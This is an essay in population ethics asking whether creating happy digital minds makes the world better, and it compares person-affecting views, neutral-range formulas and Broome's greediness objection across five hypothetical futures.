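# Is creating flourishing digital minds morally neutral? Person-affecting views and the value of futures full of artificial minds

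## The question and the ideas it rests on

A digital mind is a computer system with a well-being of its own, so that its life can go well or badly for it. Suppose a society knows how to build such minds and has computing capacity to spare. It can fill the spare machines with digital minds that lead contented lives, or it can leave the machines idle. Neither choice benefits or harms anyone who already exists. Does it matter morally which one the society makes?

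The question belongs to population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices about how many individuals will ever live, and which ones. Philosophers in that field have long argued over whether the happiness a child would have counts in favour of having the child. Some hold that it does, because each additional good life makes the world better. Others hold that an extra happy life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself, though it may bring joy to parents and friends. People who hold the second view should, it seems, also be indifferent to whether idle machines are used to create digital minds, even if the machines could hold a trillion good lives.

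Asking the question requires assuming, for the sake of argument, that digital minds can have good lives. This assumption does not depend on any one theory of what makes a life good. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) raises the possibility of digital minds with few or no conscious experiences but strong desires, which could be well off if a life goes well when desires are fulfilled. It is unsettled whether any present system has well-being. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that leading theories leave open that the technology to build systems with well-being already exists, but concedes that most people, perhaps even most philosophers, would reject the idea. The dispute over neutrality does not depend on the answer, because it concerns what would follow if digital minds could have good lives.

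### Counting well-being

Philosophers who compare populations start by giving each individual a well-being level, a number for how good a whole life is for the one who lives it. A life above zero is worth living, and a life below zero, such as one of pain that nothing makes up for, is not. Equal differences between the numbers must represent equal differences in well-being, so the step from 30 to 60 is as large as the step from 60 to 90.

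The simplest way to use these numbers is to add them up. According to the total view, or totalism, one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater sum of well-being, which is the number of individuals multiplied by their average level. Hilary Greaves points out in *Population axiology*, a survey of theories that rank populations, that the total view makes sense only with a fixed zero point, because an extra life raises the sum exactly when its level is above zero. In the society with idle machines, each contented mind would add its own level to the total and take nothing from anyone else, so the total view implies that filling the machines is better.

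Philosophers use the term "mere addition" for a change that creates new individuals with lives worth living and leaves everyone else's well-being the same. Many people resist the idea that a mere addition improves the world. The best-known statement of this reaction comes from Jan Narveson's *Moral Problems of Population* (1973): "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." In *Should We Value Population?* (2005), John Broome named it "the intuition of neutrality". He has this intuition himself and thinks it is the most common one on the subject, but he ultimately rejects it.

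The neutrality intuition matters in practice. When governments make roads safer, some of the people they save go on to have children, who have children in turn, and the well-being of all these descendants will generally be much greater than that of the people saved. Economists who put a value on road safety leave the descendants out, and Broome knew of only one exception, a theoretical paper. Scarcity cannot explain why we value extending existing lives but are indifferent to adding new ones. Each newcomer to a crowded planet does leave less for the rest, but people already alive use up resources too, and nobody concludes that society should stop keeping them alive. Scarcity is also irrelevant to the idle machines, whose capacity would otherwise go unused.

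### Where the slogan came from

The reasoning behind the slogan first appeared six years before the slogan itself, in Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967). The paper tries to answer a common objection to utilitarianism, the doctrine that actions are right in so far as they promote happiness. The objection was that if utilitarians are right, everyone must have as many children as possible, so long as the children's happiness would exceed their misery.

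Narveson first sets aside what he calls indirect effects, meaning the difference a child makes to parents, neighbours and the economy. These can give reasons for or against having children, but the objection works only if the direct effect, the child's own happiness, gives a reason too. Narveson reads the classical utilitarians as holding that everyone should be as happy as possible, which has the logical form "if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible". A rule of that form doesn't require any particular number of people to exist.

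He then asks whose happiness a birth increases. In his example, the king of Fervia announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon join the country. The average does rise, but only because the word "Fervians" now covers the Martians too, and no existing Fervian is any happier. Narveson thinks the same change in who is counted lies behind the claim that a happy child raises the general happiness. Side effects apart, the birth makes nobody already alive happier, and the child is not happier than before, because the child did not exist before.

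The Fervian story is a stronger objection to judging by average happiness than to judging by total happiness. When the Martians join Fervia, they bring their happiness with them, but the total in the universe stays the same. By contrast, the birth of a happy child adds happiness that would not otherwise have existed. A defender of the total view can therefore agree that the king is a fraud and still think that the child's birth makes the world better.

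Narveson takes up that thought through a case close to the choice about the idle machines. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had asked readers to compare a universe of one million happy beings with one of two million, all equally happy. Smart preferred the larger universe and admitted he would not know how to argue with someone who did not. Narveson thinks there is nothing to argue about, because the size of population one likes is a matter of taste. On his account, all moral reasons come from people whom our actions could benefit or injure. He holds that morality does not require us to create more people so as to have more duties, just as the duty to keep promises does not require us to make as many promises as possible.

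Narveson still thought it wrong to create miserable lives. In his view, people break the duty to prevent suffering only if someone suffers whose suffering they could have prevented. There is such a person when a couple knowingly have a wretched child, but not when a couple decline to have a happy one.

Theron Pummer challenges this combination in *Adding happy people*. If adding suffering to the world is bad wherever one puts it, he argues, it is hard to see why adding happiness should not be good wherever one puts it. He imagines a button that would create billions of happy people on lush planets, with happy descendants, without burdening or harming anyone, and believes it would be wrong not to press it. The example is Smart's preference with larger numbers, and a neutralist does not have to be moved by it, but should explain why misery and happiness count so differently.

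Derek Parfit, replying to Narveson in *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, described the disagreement as one between two kinds of principle. An impersonal principle, such as "We ought to increase happiness", leads towards the total view. A person-affecting principle might be "It is better to do what affects people for the better". Philosophers now use "person-affecting view" for a family of positions. On some of these, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. On others, only the interests of certain people count, such as those who already exist.

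### Three questions in one slogan

Part of the slogan's appeal is that it leaves open what exactly "we" are neutral about, and readers have interpreted it differently. Broome takes it as a claim about which states of the world are better. Johann Frick's dissertation, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014), defends a claim about moral reasons. The slogan raises at least three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

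A digital mind at welfare level 60 has a life that is good for it. It does not follow that existing is better for it than never existing, because a mind that never exists may have no welfare level to compare with. Narveson made this point about a child, who has no welfare level before it exists.

Asking whether the world is better for containing the mind means comparing two states of affairs. Broome formulates neutrality as the answer that a world with an extra person is neither better nor worse than an otherwise identical world without that person. Someone could agree that nobody benefits from being created and still think the larger world better, as Smart did.

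Does anyone have a reason to create the mind? Greaves explains why the fact that an outcome would be better does not by itself create an obligation to bring it about. That fact presumably gives some moral reason to do so, but other reasons may easily override it, and it is disputable whether people must always do what is best. Broome describes a couple who would make the world better by having a child but who may do nothing wrong by remaining childless. Frick, by contrast, argues that we have a strong moral reason to avoid creating someone whose life we can foresee would be too bad to be worth living, but that the prospect of a worthwhile life gives us no moral reason to create anyone. Philosophers call this pair of claims the procreation asymmetry.

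Narveson's later position shows how far the answers can differ. In *Population and Having Children Now*, he looks back on his early papers after giving up utilitarianism. He still denies that parents benefit the child they create, since there is no one to benefit. Yet he says "of course" the existence of people leading good lives is normally a good thing, and a reason, so far as it goes, for having them. So although he coined the slogan, he no longer seems neutral about the value of happy people. He still rejects any duty to create them that others could enforce.

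### Why digital minds sharpen the question

The puzzle is somewhat academic in the case of children. Every child affects its parents, and other people too when it eats, works and votes, so real cases never isolate the value of the new life. Broome concedes that his example, in which one more person makes no difference to anyone else, is implausible. Parents can also have only a few children, and they cannot choose a child's level of well-being.

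Digital minds would loosen all these limits. Software can be copied quickly, and Mogensen, Saad and Butlin expect that the population of conscious AI systems could explode if there are incentives to build them and nothing holds developers back. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom give the fullest account of what this would mean in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They coin the term "super-beneficiary" for a being superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they think there are many ways to make one.

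The first of their nine routes is reproductive capacity, since a mind that runs as software can multiply as fast as the hardware allows. Its cost of living may be far lower than a human's, and its subjective speed may be far higher, perhaps thousands of times, giving it thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Evolution has left human pleasure sparse and dulled by boredom, but designers could shift the balance towards enjoyment (hedonic skew) or produce bliss more intense than any human brain can (hedonic range). If well-being depends on satisfied preferences, designers could give a mind preferences that take almost no resources to satisfy, such as a wish that there be at least fourteen stars, or, more problematically, preferences of superhuman strength. If well-being also includes goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds could have more of those too.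 The last route is mind scale. The size of mind that yields the most well-being per unit of resources may be tiny or gigantic, and it would be an odd coincidence if it were exactly human.

Several of these routes depend on a particular theory of well-being, and Shulman and Bostrom call the case for bliss beyond the human range speculative. The routes based on low living costs and fast copying require much weaker assumptions. But as they mention in a footnote, it is unclear whether an exact duplicate is a new individual or just another running instance of the old one. Someone who wanted to create a trillion separate lives might therefore have to make the minds differ.

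Our view of all this depends heavily on whether we accept the slogan. On views that value creating good lives, failing to create super-beneficiaries would lose most of the value the future could have. If we have duties only to existing people, we have no duty to create any super-beneficiaries, and we have a duty not to create them if they would harm us, for instance by acquiring a stronger claim to our resources.

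### Five futures

A simplified example shows where the views differ. It has 10 billion existing people and five possible futures, four of which include 1 trillion digital minds. Each digital mind is a distinct individual, and its well-being is measured on the same scale as the humans'. The trillion is an assumption, though *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) asked experts when digital minds might match a trillion humans in their collective capacity for welfare.

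| Future | Level of the 10 billion people | Level of the 1 trillion digital minds | Total well-being (billions of units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans Only | 80 | none exist | 800 |
| Content Minds | 80 | 60 | 60,800 |
| Joyful Minds | 80 | 90 | 90,800 |
| Costly Minds | 70 | 60 | 60,700 |
| Helpful Minds | 90 | 60 | 60,900 |

The total view ranks Joyful Minds best, then Helpful Minds, Content Minds, Costly Minds and, far behind, Humans Only. The humans' welfare has little effect on this ranking. In Costly Minds, each human is 10 units worse off than in Humans Only, a total loss of 100 billion units, but a trillion digital minds with a welfare level of just 0.1 each would make up for it.

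Content Minds and Joyful Minds are mere additions to Humans Only. On the neutrality intuition, neither is better or worse than Humans Only, although their digital minds enjoy 60,000 and 90,000 billion units of well-being. Costly Minds and Helpful Minds also change how existing people fare, so the slogan does not apply to them directly. A neutralist would presumably want to say that Costly Minds is worse than Humans Only because the humans lose 10 units each, that Helpful Minds is better because they gain 10 each, and that the added lives do not count for or against either outcome.

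## How person-affecting views arrive at neutrality

Content Minds and Joyful Minds are mere additions to Humans Only, and person-affecting views supply an argument that neither improves the world. The argument rests on a principle that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, call the Person Affecting Restriction: if an outcome A is better than an outcome B, then A is better than B for at least one individual in A or B. The same goes for "worse". The argument applies to the idle machines as follows.

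1. One outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone.
2. Content Minds is not better than Humans Only for any of the 10 billion people, who are at level 80 in both.
3. Existing is not better for anyone than never existing, so Content Minds is not better than Humans Only for any of the digital minds.
4. Therefore Content Minds is not better than Humans Only.

The same steps with "worse" in place of "better" show that Content Minds is not worse either. Together these results amount to the neutrality intuition, though they leave open whether the two futures are equally good or cannot be ranked. The argument does not depend on how well off the digital minds are, so it applies equally to Joyful Minds and to any degree of bliss.

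The restriction also protects neutrality against the view that adding minds can make an outcome worse even when it harms no one. The average view, which ranks populations by their average well-being, implies that Content Minds is worse than Humans Only, because the average falls from 80 to about 60. Yet no human loses anything, and the digital minds have lives worth living. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that the restriction therefore rules out the average view, whether or not existing can be better for someone than never existing.

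The argument depends mostly on the claim about never existing. Greaves explains why in *Week 3*, a set of seminar handouts on person-affecting theories. If a good life were better for a digital mind than never existing, a mere addition would be better for the newcomer and worse for no one. According to the Pareto principle, which few philosophers dispute, such a change would be an improvement.

### Is a good life better than never existing?

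Broome argues that it is not better for a person to live than never to have lived. If it were better for her, then never having lived would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, "there would have been no her for it to be worse for".

Greaves separates two assumptions in this reasoning. The first is that "A is better for X than B" can be true only if X exists, because "better for" relates two outcomes and a person, and a relation cannot hold if one of the things it relates is missing. The second is that if A is better for X than B, this would be true whichever outcome came about. Together they imply that one outcome can be better for someone than another only if that person exists in both.

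Rabinowicz accepts that X must exist for the comparison to hold, but denies that it has to hold in both outcomes. He sketched this reply in a footnote to *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009) and developed it with Arrhenius. They treat outcomes as abstract, so an outcome can figure in a comparison even if it never happens. Persons are concrete and exist only if they live. If society creates a digital mind, as in Content Minds, then the mind exists along with the two outcomes being compared, and it can be true that living is better for it. It follows that never existing is worse for it. If society leaves the machines idle, as in Humans Only, the mind does not exist, so the comparison does not hold and no mind is worse off for never having been created.

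Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suspect that people insist on the comparison holding in both outcomes out of habit, because we nearly always compare outcomes in which the person exists either way. Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, object that Broome's type of argument proves too much. If facts about what is better for someone had to hold however the world turned out, they would have to hold even if that person were never born. Since any of us might never have been born, nothing would be better for anyone, not even relief from pain. One can avoid this by requiring only that the comparison hold in the two outcomes compared, but Greaves concedes in her handouts that this limit makes the requirement harder to justify. Greaves and Cusbert conclude only that if existing cannot be better than never existing, it must be for some other reason.

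Ordinarily, one future is better for someone than another if that person has a higher level of well-being in it. A digital mind in Content Minds has a level of 60, but it has no level in Humans Only, so there is nothing to compare with the 60.

Some philosophers reply that a person who never exists has a well-being level of zero. Melinda Roberts argues that such a person has no properties, and that this empty set of properties adds up to zero well-being. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think she contradicts herself, because having zero well-being is itself a property. Broome makes a similar point with an analogy: logic has no temperature, but that doesn't mean it is at zero degrees and colder than the ocean. Bykvist (2007), in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, considers defining a thing as neutral for someone whenever it is neither good nor bad for them, which would make the number 6 neutral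 for all of us. Assigning zero to people who never exist would also have a strange result for egalitarians, who could achieve perfect equality only by bringing every existing person down to zero.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz agree that people who don't exist have no level of well-being, but they deny that every comparison must be between levels. If each person had a guardian angel who cared only about that person, the angel would prefer no life to a life of torment for its charge, and a life at level 60 to no life. On their account, an outcome is better for someone if one ought to prefer it for that person's sake. A higher level is always better for a person who exists in both outcomes, but an outcome can also be better for someone without raising their level. They admit that this definition may be circular, because "for that person's sake" may simply mean "caring only about what is better for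 that person".

Bykvist accepts that the angel would have these preferences, but explains them differently. He distinguishes an absolute benefit, a state that is good for you, from a comparative benefit, a state that leaves you better off than you would otherwise have been. A dying patient whose treatment dulls the pain receives only a comparative benefit. When society creates a digital mind at level 60, the mind receives only an absolute one. The angel favours the life because it is good, and would oppose a terrible life because it is bad. Never existing can be valuable for what it prevents, as a vaccine is. But a vaccinated person enjoys good health, whereas no one can enjoy never having existed, so Bykvist denies that it is a benefit.

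Broome's short argument looks weak after these replies, but the argument from missing levels holds up better. It shows that a mind's gain from being created cannot be a rise in its well-being level. The premise behind neutrality therefore stands if "better for" means a gain of that kind, as Bykvist thinks, but fails if it means what one should prefer for someone's sake. Philosophers still disagree about whether existence can be better for a person than non-existence. Johansson (2010), in *Being and Betterness*, rejects Roberts's reasons for thinking it can but defends the claim on other grounds, and *Glad to be alive* (2023) also defends it.

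Someone can accept neutrality and still think, as Rabinowicz does, that a life at any positive level is better for its owner than non-existence. He holds that adding such a life need not make the world better, because what is good for a person and what is good for the world are different things. He must then restrict the Pareto principle to outcomes containing the same people, because, as he notes, it would otherwise contradict neutrality. His neutrality therefore cannot rest on the numbered argument and needs other support.

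Arrhenius (2015) shows in *The Affirmative Answer to the Existential Question and the Person Affecting Restriction* that combining the restriction with the view that good lives benefit their owners leads to a conclusion of the kind Parfit called repugnant. If the digital minds in Helpful Minds were at level 1 instead of 60, that future would still, on this combined view, be better than Humans Only for everyone who would exist in either, and it is hard to deny that it would be better overall. Now suppose there were vastly more digital minds, and compare that future with an equally large one in which everyone, human and digital, is at level 2. Even people who care only slightly about the worst off should agree that, with enough minds, the equal future is at least as good. It follows that an enormous population of lives barely worth living is better than 10 billion people at level 80. Many people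 were drawn to person-affecting views in the hope of avoiding such conclusions.

### Whose interests count?

There is another way to make the slogan precise. Instead of asking whether a digital mind gains by existing, one can specify whose well-being counts when futures are compared. Greaves, following Arrhenius, sets out three versions:

- **Presentism** counts only those who exist now. The idea behind it is that morality holds among contemporaries, like the rules of a club.
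- **Necessitarianism** counts only those who will exist whichever option we choose. Its motive is close to Narveson's, that morality concerns how we treat whatever people there are going to be anyway.
- **Actualism** counts everyone who actually exists at some time, including people who exist because of our choice. Actualists hold that merely possible people have no interests to protect.

To apply each version, we add up the well-being of those who count. Anyone who doesn't exist in a future contributes nothing to its total. The table gives the totals in billions of units.

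| Future | Presentism and necessitarianism | Actualism, if society leaves the machines idle | Actualism, if society creates the digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans Only | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Content Minds | 800 | 800 | 60,800 |
| Joyful Minds | 800 | 800 | 90,800 |
| Costly Minds | 700 | 700 | 60,700 |
| Helpful Minds | 900 | 900 | 60,900 |

Presentists and necessitarians rank these futures the same way, because the 10 billion people exist now and will exist whatever society does, while the digital minds do not exist yet and need never exist. Helpful Minds comes out best, Costly Minds worst, and the other three futures tie. A neutralist would want this ranking, except that Content Minds ties with Joyful Minds. That tie may be troubling, because every digital mind is 30 units better off in Joyful Minds and nobody is worse off.

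Necessitarians can partly avoid this tie. Suppose society has already committed to creating the trillion minds and only has to choose between level 60 and level 90. The minds will exist whichever it chooses, so they count, and Joyful Minds is better by 30 trillion units. Presentists must still call it a tie until the minds are running. Presentists also leave out the well-being of our great-grandchildren, which necessitarians count if the same great-grandchildren will be born whatever we do.

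But the necessitarian ranking of two futures now depends on what else society could do, and this can make the rankings circular from one choice to the next. Adapting an example of Greaves's, imagine three possible digital minds, X, Y and Z. Society can run X at welfare level 10 with Y at 5, or Y at 10 with Z at 5, or Z at 10 with X at 5. When only two of these options are available, exactly one mind exists in both, and the ranking depends only on that mind's welfare. Running Y and Z beats running X and Y, because Y rises from 5 to 10. In the same way, running Z and X beats running Y and Z, and running X and Y beats running Z and X. If all three options are available, no mind exists in every one of them, and all three tie. Necessitarians can answer that no circle arises within a single choice. Their critics think it is part of the meaning of "better" that if one thing is better than a second,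 and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

Actualism has a different oddity, which is that the value of creating a digital mind depends on whether anyone creates it. If society leaves the machines idle, the digital minds never exist and don't count, so Content Minds would have been no better than Humans Only. If society creates them, they do count, and Content Minds is better by 60,000 billion units. In Costly Minds, actualism approves of whichever choice society makes. If society doesn't create the minds, Costly Minds would have been worse than Humans Only, with a total of 700 billion units instead of 800 billion. If society does create them, each human loses 10 units, but Costly Minds is far better, with 60,700 billion units instead of 800 billion.

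The reverse can happen too. Suppose society could raise every human to 90 by creating a trillion digital minds in lasting pain, at level −60. If it refrains, the suffering minds never exist, and actualists must say it missed an improvement, since each human would have gained 10 units. If it creates them, the minds count and the total falls to −59,100. Whatever society does, actualism implies that the alternative would have been better. Greaves calls such cases performance dilemmas.

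Bykvist explains that this matters in practice because we consult a moral theory to decide what to do. If the rightness of an act depends on whether we perform it, we must know what we will do before we can tell whether it is right, and by then there is nothing left to decide. He raises the same problem for Rabinowicz's account, on which an unhappy life is worse for someone than non-existence only if that person exists. Greaves lists two replies for actualists. They might say that actualism is a standard for judging acts afterwards, not a procedure for making decisions. Or they might adopt ratificationism, the rule that one should choose only an option that would still look best once chosen. This rule does not help with the examples above. When society must choose between Humans Only and Costly Minds, both options pass the test, and when society can profit from digital suffering, neither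 option passes.

### Miserable minds and the procreation asymmetry

Presentism and necessitarianism also face a problem because they make us neutral about creating miserable digital minds as well as happy ones. In a sixth future, the 10 billion people are at level 80 and a trillion digital minds are at −60. These minds do not exist now and need never exist, so their pain does not count, and this future ties with Humans Only. If their pain made each human even one unit better off, this future would rank above Humans Only.

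The numbered argument at the start of this section leads to the same conclusion. If we cannot compare a good life with never existing, we cannot compare a terrible one with it either. Broome's reasoning still applies, because if the miserable mind had never existed, there would have been no mind for whom that was better. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz describe a choice between two equally large future populations of different people. In one, everyone has an excellent life, and in the other, everyone has a hellish one. People alive today fare the same either way. Since no future person exists in both outcomes, neither outcome is better for anyone, and the restriction implies that the excellent future is not better than the hellish one. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find it hard to believe that anyone would seriously accept both premises after seeing this.

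People who refuse to compare existence with non-existence can still say that creating one tortured person is worse than creating nobody, provided they reject the person-affecting restriction. This restriction says that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. Many of them reject it, as Broome and Parfit do. They can then say that the life is bad for the person who lives it and that the world is worse for containing it. The Center for Reducing Suffering overlooks this option in *Note on Pummer's "Worseness of nonexistence"*, which claims that people who refuse the comparison cannot call creating the tortured person worse.

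Even people who allow the comparison have to amend the restriction. Suppose society decides not to create the miserable minds. Those minds then never exist, so Humans Only is better for nobody, and we cannot rank it higher under the restriction as worded. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz therefore adopt Nils Holtug's wider version, on which A can be better than B if it would be better for someone who would exist in at least one of the two outcomes. Humans Only would have been better for the miserable minds had society created them, so we can rank it higher whatever society does.

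Neutralists who count only some people's interests need a different repair, the procreation asymmetry. In terms of value, the asymmetry is that adding a life below zero makes the world worse, but adding a life above zero does not make it better. A presentist or necessitarian who accepts this counts the newcomers' well-being only when it is negative. The sixth future then scores −59,200 and ranks far below Humans Only. The ranking of the original five futures does not change, because none of them contains a life below zero. Actualists can also escape their performance dilemma by counting the misery that each option would bring about, whether or not society chooses that option.

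The asymmetry gives the verdicts that neutralists want, but it has to be added because nothing in the simple versions implies it. Greaves observes that rejecting comparisons with non-existence makes it easier to deny that we have reasons to create happy people, but harder to explain why we have reasons not to create miserable ones. Narveson's explanation was that only the wretched child ever exists to complain. Timothy Sprigge replied that a happy child would have grounds for gratitude. Parfit considered a principle that, other things being equal, forbids making things bad or worse for anyone who ever exists. This rules out creating a mind at −60, because its life is bad for it, but does not rule out leaving a happy mind uncreated, because then nobody has a bad life. But a life at 60 is good for its owner in the same sense that a life at −60 is bad for its owner. Parfit's principle yields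 the asymmetry only because it forbids what is bad for people without requiring what is good for them, which is much the same imbalance that neutralists were trying to explain. Frick looks for a deeper explanation in the nature of moral reasons.

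## What "neutral" can mean when futures are ranked

Person-affecting arguments establish at most that a mere addition makes the world neither better nor worse. Presentists and necessitarians go further when they call Humans Only, Content Minds and Joyful Minds a tie, because they treat the worlds with and without the newcomers as equally good. The inference is natural, since two suitcases weigh the same if neither is heavier, but Broome shows that treating the worlds as equally good leads to a contradiction.

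Suppose that Content Minds and Joyful Minds are each exactly as good as Humans Only. Then they must be equally good, because two things equal to a third are equal to each other. But Joyful Minds is plainly better, because it is better for a trillion individuals and worse for nobody.

The last step needs only the Pareto principle for futures that contain the same individuals, not the total view. Rabinowicz accepts this principle even though he aims to defend neutrality against Broome. Presentists can reject it, but only if they continue to rank Content Minds and Joyful Minds as equally good.

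Broome's proof allows at most one neutral level. If adding a mind at wellbeing level 60 left the world just as good, adding one at 61 would make it better and adding one at 59 would make it worse. Broome allows that the neutral level might depend on how many people already exist and how well off they are. But Narveson's slogan covers happy people in general, from the moderately contented to the very happy, so being neutral about all of them requires another sense of "neutral".

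### A range of neutral levels

People often decline to rank two things without thinking them equal. Qizilbash's *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality* compares an excellent French meal with an excellent Italian one. Suppose neither is better, and that a second, slightly better French meal would not be better than the Italian one either. If that made them equally good, both French meals would be as good as the Italian one, and so as good as each other. But the second French meal is better than the first, so the French and Italian meals must be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Broome's own example is Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight for the Free French.

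Neutralists can likewise hold that Content Minds and Joyful Minds are each incomparable with Humans Only, and that Joyful Minds is better than Content Minds. This is consistent because incomparability, unlike equality, is not transitive.

Broome calls the band of levels at which additions have this effect the neutral range. Adding a life below the range makes the world worse, and adding one above it, if any level is above it, makes the world better. Broome thinks some people would welcome adding an extremely good life for its own sake, but he also allows that the range may have no upper limit. Rabinowicz sees strong reason to put the bottom of the range at zero, because if it were higher, adding some lives that are good for those who live them would make the world worse.

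The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson turned the idea into a formula, and philosophers on both sides of the dispute now use versions of it. Take any level c within the neutral range. The value of a future at c is the sum, over everyone who ever lives in it, of

(well-being level − c).

A new life raises the sum only if its wellbeing level exceeds c. One future is better than another only if it has the higher value at every c in the range. If it has the higher value at some c and the lower value at others, the two futures are incomparable. If the range contains only zero, the formula becomes the total view.

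Suppose the neutral range runs from 0 to 100, so that every digital mind in the five futures falls inside it. The table gives the values, in billions of units, at 0, 60 and 100.

| Future | c = 0 | c = 60 | c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans Only | 800 | 200 | −200 |
| Content Minds | 60,800 | 200 | −40,200 |
| Joyful Minds | 90,800 | 30,200 | −10,200 |
| Costly Minds | 60,700 | 100 | −40,300 |
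| Helpful Minds | 60,900 | 300 | −40,100 |

Content Minds is 60,000 ahead of Humans Only at c = 0 and 40,000 behind at c = 100, so the two are incomparable. Joyful Minds is also incomparable with Humans Only, since it is 90,000 ahead at c = 0 and 10,000 behind at c = 100. But Joyful Minds beats Content Minds by 30,000 at every c. So for mere additions, the formula gives the results neutralists want.

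### Greedy neutrality

Problems arise when the new minds also affect people who already exist. Costly Minds is 59,900 ahead of Humans Only at c = 0 and 40,100 behind at c = 100, so the two are incomparable, even though every existing person loses 10 units and the only other change is one that neutralists call neutral. Helpful Minds is also incomparable with Humans Only, even though every existing person gains 10 units.

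Far fewer than a trillion minds can bring this about. In Costly Minds, the humans lose a total of 100 billion units. At c = 0, each digital mind at level 60 contributes 60 units, so more than about 1.67 billion minds, one for every six people, are enough to keep that future from being worse than Humans Only. In Helpful Minds, the humans gain 100 billion units. At c = 100, each digital mind contributes −40 units, so more than 2.5 billion minds, one for every four people, are enough to keep that future from being better.

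If the range has no upper limit, additions can even more easily keep a gain from making a future better. No life is then too happy to be neutral, which is the most literal reading of the slogan. Adding a single digital mind at level 60 is enough to offset a gain of 100 billion units on some values of c, because those values are so high that subtracting c once more outweighs the gain.

Broome calls such neutrality "greedy" because it can neutralise good and bad things. His argument that any neutral range is greedy does not rely on the formula, and it also applies to the five futures with one addition. In Dull Minds, the people are at 80 and the trillion digital minds at 50.

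1. Dull Minds is a mere addition to Humans Only within the neutral range, so it is not worse than Humans Only.
2. Costly Minds is better than Dull Minds. The same individuals exist in both, each human loses 10 units, each digital mind gains 10, and there are a hundred digital minds for every human.
3. Therefore Costly Minds is not worse than Humans Only. If it were, Dull Minds, which is worse than Costly Minds, would also be worse than Humans Only, contrary to step 1.

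People can accept the second step without ranking futures by total well-being. Broome designed his example to appeal to egalitarians too, and in this case those who gain are the worst off. A matching argument, with the digital minds at 70 instead of 50, shows that Helpful Minds is not better than Humans Only.

A neutralist who wants to say that Costly Minds is worse than Humans Only must therefore reject the second step or give up the transitivity of "better than". Rejecting the second step means claiming that a loss to one human outweighs equal gains to a hundred digital minds, even when all of them exist in both futures. That is hard to defend unless digital minds matter less than humans. Rabinowicz notes that steps of this kind are less compelling when each loser loses far more than each gainer gains. If the humans fell from 80 to 5 so that each digital mind could rise by one unit, many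 people would doubt that this was an improvement.

Broome thinks greed shows that we have not found what we meant by neutrality. Going from Humans Only to Costly Minds makes the humans worse off, which is bad, and adds digital minds, which is neutral. A bad change combined with a neutral one should be bad overall.

### Climate change and Broome's verdict

The neutrality intuition was useful because it seemed to let people evaluating roads, taxes or schools ignore how these affect the number of people who will ever live. Broome's larger complaint is that they can't ignore those effects if neutrality is greedy. His main example is global warming.

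In a later restatement, *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, Broome draws on estimates by Tamma Carleton and colleagues. On a pessimistic path of emissions, climate change would cause 73 deaths per 100,000 people in 2100, or around 7 million deaths. Moderately strenuous efforts to limit it would reduce this to about 1.5 million. But climate change will also alter the number of people ever born. People who die young have no more children, and rising seas will force many others to move. In Bangladesh, ten million people live within a metre of sea level. Broome does not predict whether the population will rise or fall as a result, but he expects the difference to be large. He knows of no mechanism that would return the population to its former path, so a few extra people now mean some extra people in every later generation.

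If those extra or missing lives fall within the neutral range, there are probably enough of them to cancel the badness of the deaths, and we would have to conclude that global warming is probably neutral rather than bad. Broome finds this absurd and says the intuition "has to go". He thinks there is at most one neutral level, so adding a person will generally make the world better or worse.

Broome considers avoiding the problem by giving less weight to well-being the later it comes. Most of the effects on population lie far in the future, so discounting would shrink them. But it would also imply that the killing of thousands in Caesar's Gallic Wars was far worse than the killing of millions in the Second World War. Broome adds that discounting has no real connection with the problem, since it would not help if the population changed unnaturally fast. A digital population could change that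 fast. If society can copy a trillion minds within a few years, even a steep discount rate will leave most of their well-being in the calculation.

Broome's replacement for the neutral range has a similar difficulty. He thinks there is a single neutral level, but that its location is vague. If it could lie anywhere from 0 to 100, it is indeterminate whether Costly Minds is better or worse than Humans Only. Rabinowicz points out that this indeterminacy spreads just as incomparability does, and asks why it should be more credible than incomparability in the case of global warming. In *Weighing Lives*, the book to which Rabinowicz is replying, Broome grants that choosing in practice is equally difficult on both accounts. He defends his view by saying that he does not offer vagueness as an interpretation of neutrality, so nobody should expect it to behave like something neutral. That is a fair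 point about the word "neutral", but if it is absurd to be unable to say that climate change is bad, Broome's theory is open to the same complaint unless he makes the zone of vagueness narrow.

### Neutral or negligible?

Rabinowicz answers the charge of greed by distinguishing two meanings of "neutral". In the first, adding a neutral thing leaves the value of the world exactly as it was, like adding zero to a sum, so adding it to something bad must give a bad result. In the second, adding a neutral thing on its own makes the world neither better nor worse. Broome's original statement of the intuition uses the second meaning, which does not imply that additions leave everything else as it was. A world with an extra person is incomparable with the world without her, which is different from the two being equally good.

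Rabinowicz calls a change "strongly neutral" if it is neutral and also never disturbs a ranking, so that a world that is better than another remains better when the change is made to it alone. A future in which the 10 billion people live at 90, with no digital minds, is better than Humans Only. If adding digital minds at 60 were strongly neutral, Helpful Minds would therefore be better than Humans Only too. Greed proves that additions are not strongly neutral. Rabinowicz agrees with Broome on this, but denies that anything follows about whether additions are neutral.

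Qizilbash takes the same view. He calls the claim that there is a neutral range the "core" intuition, and he notes that Broome's 2012 book on climate change includes the further condition that, when the added people fall in the neutral range, an outcome is better overall if it is better for the existing people and worse overall if it is worse for them. Qizilbash is willing to accept that Broome refutes this further condition, since defenders of the core intuition never relied on it.

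Johann Frick, who defends the procreation asymmetry, discusses Broome's objection in *On the survival of humanity* (2017). According to Qizilbash, Frick calls the further condition the "non-greediness principle" and gives reasons to reject it.

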